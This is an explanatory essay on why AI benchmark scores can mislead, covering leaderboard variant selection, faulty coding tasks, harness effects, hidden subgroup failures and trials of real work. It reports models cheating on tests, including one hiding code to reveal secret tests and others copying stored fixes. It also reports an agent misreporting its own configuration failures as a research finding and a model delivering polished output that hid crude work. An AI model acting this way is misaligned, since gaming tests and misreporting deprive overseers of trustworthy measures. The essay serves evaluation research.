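On 500 new questions, the winning variant would again score 70% on average. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would cut it from 3.2 points to 1.6.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants of a model privately, publish one variant's score and withdraw the rest. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants this way before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

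To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain the 17-point difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made both models and competes on the leaderboard.

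Their simulation is less convincing. According to the paper's summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to its main text, 20 variants raise it by about 50. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a reply, objects that the simulation only draws scores from a normal distribution, so the result depends entirely on the variance the researchers chose. The reply also reports another simulation, in which even 50 identical submissions produced a negligible gain.

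If the margins of error in the real experiment are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and luck alone would raise the best of ten identical submissions by about 17 points. That is far below 100, but enough to pass several competitors where scores are close together.

LMArena, which runs the site, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote. It promised that when a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, the published score will be provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. New votes do dilute the gain from luck. Half of that gain remains if a score combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 later ones, and a tenth remains with 18,000 later ones.

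A company that finds the variant Arena voters like best would keep its advantage in new votes, because that variant really is better at winning them. The Arena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this does not address the main complaint, that a company can choose that model after seeing dozens of scores.

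### Faulty questions

A faulty question usually lowers scores, but it can also reward a model for remembering the answer. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

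A model is very unlikely to pass such a test without luck or inside knowledge. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced a setting the hidden tests required. If all 82 faulty tasks are impossible without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model can score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so further gains could easily come from memory.

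OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by AI-assisted review, 249 by engineers |
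| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 16.4% figure is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. Looking only at tasks that models fail is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. In the second audit, the engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Lenient tests explain only some of the surprising passes. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, but the engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound. The best model must therefore have passed faulty tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Even if it passed every task whose tests mainly check too little, it must also have passed other faulty tasks that make up another 5% of the benchmark. On those tasks, the model may have remembered the fix or guessed the missing requirement, or the engineers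 may have judged the tasks too harshly.

OpenAI carried out both audits, partly with its own models, and it competes with other developers on these benchmarks. But the findings also count against its own earlier decisions to create SWE-bench Verified and recommend SWE-bench Pro. An independent audit would still be better evidence.

### Finding the answer or tricking the scorer

A model that can run programs and search files may look up the answer during the test instead of working it out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

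Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a test by Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This account is second-hand, and Cursor has a competing model, although that model's score fell by a similar amount.

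If these figures are right, most of the copying was unnecessary. The model had looked up the fix in 55% of all the tasks (63% of the 87.1% it solved). If it couldn't have solved any of those without the stored fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model must have solved about three quarters of them without the fix, assuming that it still solved the others. Copying therefore inflated the original score by about 14 points, or by less if the restriction also blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

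Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In its trial submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

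| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

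METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Training a model on tasks with exploitable tests may teach it to exploit tests elsewhere, since a successful exploit earns as high a training score as a real solution.

### The software around the model

The harness can change a score even when the model doesn't cheat and the questions are new. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters.

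OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a different harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that the higher score is more informative because its own products use the same settings.

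ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later tried GPT-6 Astra both ways on unpublished games. The table gives some scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
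| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. Its score of 99.9% is a valid measure of how well it plays with the memory features its developer built for it, but is misleading in a comparison with a model that lacked them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including its own, compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

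ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a standard harness and more elaborate ones. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. A more elaborate harness can do part of the task for the model. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

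### Why reusing ImageNet did little harm

Researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for years, so the reported progress might have come partly from selecting whatever happened to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images in the same way as the originals. All the classifiers scored significantly lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

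Later classifiers lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, and each point of improvement on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. If reuse had inflated the scores, the later classifiers should have lost the most, because their developers had more past results to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images and not to reuse.

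In theory, reuse can do much more damage. Suppose a test has 50,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 10,000 sets of random answers. The best set will get about 50.9% right. But if the person reverses every answer in each set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all the sets, they would get about 64% right without reading the questions. With k submissions and n questions, the gain from picking the best set grows roughly with √(ln k / n), while the gain from the majority vote grows with √(k / n).

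Researchers normally use test scores only to choose between a few plausible designs, which reveals little about individual answers. Their classifiers also make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. ImageNet's usual test set also has 50,000 images, enough that even among a thousand unrelated classifiers with a true accuracy of 75%, the best score would be only about 0.6 points too high. These explanations are plausible, but the new test images alone cannot show how much each contributed.

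This reassurance applies only partly to language models. The leading models' scores held up on GSM1k, much as the ranking of the image classifiers did. But Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models from near the top of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. A model whose accuracy falls by 8% can drop below one that scored several points lower on the original test.

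ImageNet developers mostly trained their classifiers on a fixed set of images that excluded the test images, so the main risk was selecting classifiers by their test scores. A language model can be trained on the test questions or similar ones, or it can look up the answers during the test, and none of these requires thousands of submissions. Many language model tests are also much smaller. With 500 questions instead of 50,000, the error from luck is ten times as large.

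## How can performance on the real task be measured?

Some measures of a model's performance are closer than others to the outcome people care about. Researchers can change the questions so that a shortcut stops working. They can also give the model work that people are paid to do and ask professionals whether they would accept the result, or run a trial to see whether people achieve more with the model than without it. Measures closer to the outcome generally take longer and cost more, and even they can miss something.

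### Tests that break a shortcut

The easiest check is to remove part of the input that the task requires and see how well a model still scores. The classifier that scored 67% on SNLI never saw the premise, and a developer can similarly hide the passage from a reading question or the picture from a question about an image. A high score shows that the test has a shortcut, but a model given the full input may not use it. The check also misses shortcuts that need the whole input, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

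Pairs of examples that differ by a small edit test the model more directly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) made small changes to test examples that usually changed the correct answer. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the originals. Suppose a test with two possible answers consists of pairs whose correct answers differ, and a model solves a share k of them. On the rest, it relies on a feature that the edit doesn't change, so it gives both versions the same answer and gets one right. Its accuracy is then (1 + k)/2, so an accuracy of 80% would mean that it gets both versions right in only 60% of the pairs. The method can miss a shortcut if the edits change the shortcut feature along with the answer.

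Rewording and renumbering can show whether a model depends on the exact form of a question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average, lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Critics objected that many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of 3 points is weak evidence of memorising. The large drops are harder to attribute to chance, but they were measured on models from 2024.

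A more recent test uses invented languages in which familiar word patterns lead to wrong answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules of such languages but no example outputs. In one experiment, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, then asked for either an ordinary English story or a story in a language built from those pairs. A model that merely repeated what was in its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often in both. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in 50 stories.

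| Model | No rare pairs in prompt | Rare pairs listed, English requested | Rare pairs listed, new language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama, without instruction training | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The researchers removed surplus text from the outputs in the first three rows. Those three models clearly responded to the instruction, though the list alone also had a small effect. Llama's stories did not differ reliably between the two versions with the list. Some models also produced exact translations in a task where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training datasets for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, which appeared in unrelated contexts.

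The results show that some models can follow an unfamiliar rule when common patterns suggest a different answer. They don't show how reliably a model does so in ordinary use, where it can fall back on those patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that the ability exists, and the models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

### New and secret questions

A model can't remember the answers to new questions, such as those in GSM1k, the set of new problems modelled on GSM8K, at least for a while. A program can also generate unlimited new questions from templates, but it varies only what its author thought to vary. A model that has learned the template can solve every version without being able to solve other kinds of problem.

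Test questions can also become outdated without leaking. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) estimates that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, are written as of a date that has passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, including what was then the future. Because GDPval lets models search the web, a model that takes the test later can look up what happened.

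Keeping test questions private slows leaks but does not rule them out. Anyone testing a model that runs on its company's servers must send the questions there. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test made from real freelance projects, has 230 private projects and 10 public ones (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). But the freelancers originally did the work for clients, and some of it is online. The test's makers block the known pages, though Brand and Burnham note that archives and other sites may hold copies.

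Outsiders also find it harder to check a secret test for mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks and hidden tests. A hospital or company that relies on a secret benchmark has to trust the benchmark's makers to find its faults. Publishing a random sample of the questions would let others estimate how many are faulty, but the published questions would then have to be replaced.

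### Patients hidden by an average

A single score can hide a model's failures, even when the test uses real, new data. In image classification, models that score higher on data like their training data usually also score higher on data from elsewhere, and some researchers have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported exceptions to this pattern in 2023. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for exceptions in subsets of the data that are usually averaged together.

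They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using four collections of X-rays, and tested them on a fifth. Their method, OODSelect, then searched for a subset S of the new images that minimises

corr(accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on S),

where the correlation is across models and the size of S is fixed. On all 71,433 new images the correlation was 0.86, so the models that did best on familiar data also tended to do best on the new data. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged heart or central chest.

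The search chooses its subset by looking at the models' mistakes, so it could find a pattern that exists only by chance. The researchers therefore measured the final correlations on models that were not used in the search. The correlation stayed negative even when the two sets of models had different designs. Randomly chosen images gave a strong positive correlation, as the full set did. The most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, which suggests that the subsets were not just the hardest images.

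The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Its size varies a great deal between datasets.

| Task | New examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue images, one of two test hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
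| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

These percentages are easy to misread as failure rates. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation across many models does not mean that the best one fails on every patient in the subset. Suppose an older model diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly and a newer one 80. In a group of 77 of these patients, the older model diagnoses 60 correctly and the newer one 58. Among the other 23, the older model diagnoses 15 correctly and the newer one 22. The newer model does worse on a group that makes up 77% of the patients, but the two models may disagree on only two people in that group. Those two may still matter, especially if they have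 the same disease.

The researchers had trained all these models for the specific task, using image networks for the pictures and language models such as BERT and GPT-2 for the comments. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general models that handle both images and text, without training them on these tasks, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public datasets, or both sets of images may be equally unlike that data.

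OODSelect requires hundreds or thousands of models, so a hospital testing one product would have to split its results by recorded details instead, such as diagnosis, sex or type of scanner. Accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 30 patients and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 7.3 points. At the same accuracy, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 246 patients. Splitting by recorded details also misses any group that nobody recorded.

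### Work that a professional has to accept

Other tests give models whole pieces of work. The table compares three of them, using figures from Brand and Burnham.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Source | Paid freelance projects | Professionals in banking, consulting and law | Professionals in 44 occupations |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
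| Grading | People compare the result with the freelancer's | An AI model checks a list of facts | Experts compare the result with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.6 held the best score on both RLI and APEX-Agents, so the difference between 4% and 30% comes from the tests, not the model. GDPval's 74% is the share of tasks in which experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work (60%) or called it a tie (14%). None of these scores estimates how much of the economy a model could automate. RLI is mostly design, video, audio and similar projects, and Scale AI excluded work that required talking to the client. All three tests give the model one set of instructions and grade one delivery, whereas real clients answer questions and change their minds.

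RLI scores have since risen quickly. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Opus 4.8 succeeded on only five more projects than GPT-5.5.

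Better models are probably not the only cause of the rise. The original tests allowed one hour per project, while the recent ones allowed up to 24 hours and provided over 30 professional programs and another AI agent to criticise the work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with longer time limits and better software, so those changes alone did not produce high scores.

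The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an AI agent. It tuned the agent so that its average acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then used it to grade two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.25% and 8.33% for the human graders. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice. The agent's grading rule worked on the older models but failed on the newer ones, as a shortcut does under a distribution shift.

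Expert graders can also catch faults in code that automated tests don't check for. OpenAI notes that tests written for a single change can be too strict, but they can also accept code that the project's developers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed AI-written changes (296, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

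Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes and used the results to adjust for noise in their decisions, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers accept 70% of human changes that a project had already accepted, and 35% of AI changes that pass the tests. The adjusted rate for AI would be 35/70, or 50%. An agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would then produce acceptable code for about 30% of the tasks. METR does not treat this gap between benchmark scores and acceptable code as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments.

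Epoch AI, a research organisation, used its own work as a test. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the standard for employees.

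Partial scores can make a model look much closer to success than it is. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, it meets all ten only 60% of the time. At 65% each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, though, and work that fails the standard can still save time because a person may need only a few minutes to fix a mistake. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses, but the average then leaves out work that Epoch has already partly automated.

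### Trials and field data

A randomised trial can show whether people do better with a model than without it. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them can therefore be badly wrong. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

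METR's follow-up, which used newer tools, estimated a speedup instead of a slowdown. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI among developers from the original trial and 4% less among new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered them unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial, and here their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was.

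A trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps used to make a virus. Four people with a model (5.2%) completed the main tasks, compared with five people who had only the internet (6.6%). The trial is good evidence that the models did not make most novices successful, but weak evidence about smaller effects. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%.

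Field data can cover far more people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Measuring AI's benefit by the amount of code would therefore give a very different estimate from counting releases. Downloads are closer to what users value but are still a proxy, because people can download a program and never use it, and a better program may attract no new users for months.

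### Why not measure only outcomes?

Outcome measures are often too slow to guide development. By the time the biology trial appeared, its models were more than half a year old. Outcome measures are also expensive. The RLI projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, and people have to examine every result. Because outcomes are noisy, a study may need hundreds of participants to detect an effect that a benchmark with thousands of questions could measure in an afternoon.

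Cheap tests can be used between measurements of real outcomes if someone regularly compares the test results with those outcomes, which is a check of criterion validity. The AI grader for RLI could be used to rank models between rounds of human grading, but not to estimate how many projects clients would accept. A fixed correction would not make its estimates reliable, because they were about right for the older models but too high by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8.

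Developers can also make an outcome measure less reliable by training towards it. If they reward a model for every piece of work that graders accept, the model may learn to do better work or to hide faults where graders rarely look. The bathroom picture would have earned a reward from any grader who didn't open the 3D file. More careful grading makes faults harder to hide but makes each grade more expensive. Developers therefore need at least one measure that they don't use to train models or to choose which one to release.

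### A plan for answering support requests

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' requests about orders, deliveries and refunds. The shop first has to define success. A reasonable definition is that the customer's problem is solved within 14 days, in line with the shop's rules, and without the customer having to ask again. If a customer stops replying, the request doesn't count as solved until someone has checked, because customers also stop replying when they give up.

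The shop then lists the shortcuts that could raise the assistant's score without solving more problems, and a check for each.

| Forbidden shortcut | Why it could raise the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing long, friendly answers | Graders may prefer them even when they are wrong | Show graders short and long versions with the same content and compare the grades |
| Agreeing with the customer | Customers were usually right in past requests | Edit requests so that the customer's claim contradicts the order record |
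| Giving unjustified refunds | Customers give better ratings | Have staff compare a random sample of refunds with the rules |
| Closing requests early | Silence looks like success | Contact a random sample of customers who stopped writing |
| Judging by a customer's name or spelling | Past staff may have treated some customers better | Change only the name or spelling and see whether the decision changes |
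| Finding the recorded answer | Old requests come with their solutions | Use requests that arrived after training, and hide all later notes |

The shop should also run the test without the order records. If the assistant still chooses the right action for most requests, the test has too many easy cases to show whether the assistant can use the records. Next, experienced staff would grade complete answers to new requests without knowing whether a person or the assistant wrote each answer. They should check every answer against the order record, since an answer can sound right but give the wrong delivery date.

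If the assistant passes, the shop can run a trial in which it randomly assigns customers to the assistant or to staff. Assigning customers rather than single requests prevents a person's experience with the assistant from affecting a later request that counts for the staff. Suppose staff solve 70% of requests and the shop will accept a fall of up to 3 percentage points in return for faster answers. If the assistant also solves 70%, a trial with about 3,700 customers in each group, each making one request, has an 80% chance of ruling out a larger fall.

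The average result may not hold for customers who write in a less common language. If they make up a tenth of the trial, each group will have only about 370 of them, and the shop can expect to rule out only falls larger than about 9 points. It can recruit more of these customers, or have staff keep handling their requests until it has better evidence. It should set these limits before it sees any results, so that the results can't influence its choice.

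After launch, the shop could keep sending a random 5% of customers to staff, which would show whether the assistant gets worse as products and customers change. Developers may train the assistant on customer ratings, but they should not train it on the follow-up calls or staff's refund checks. If ratings rise while the share of problems solved stays the same, the assistant has probably learned to please customers without helping them, and the shop should stop training it on ratings.
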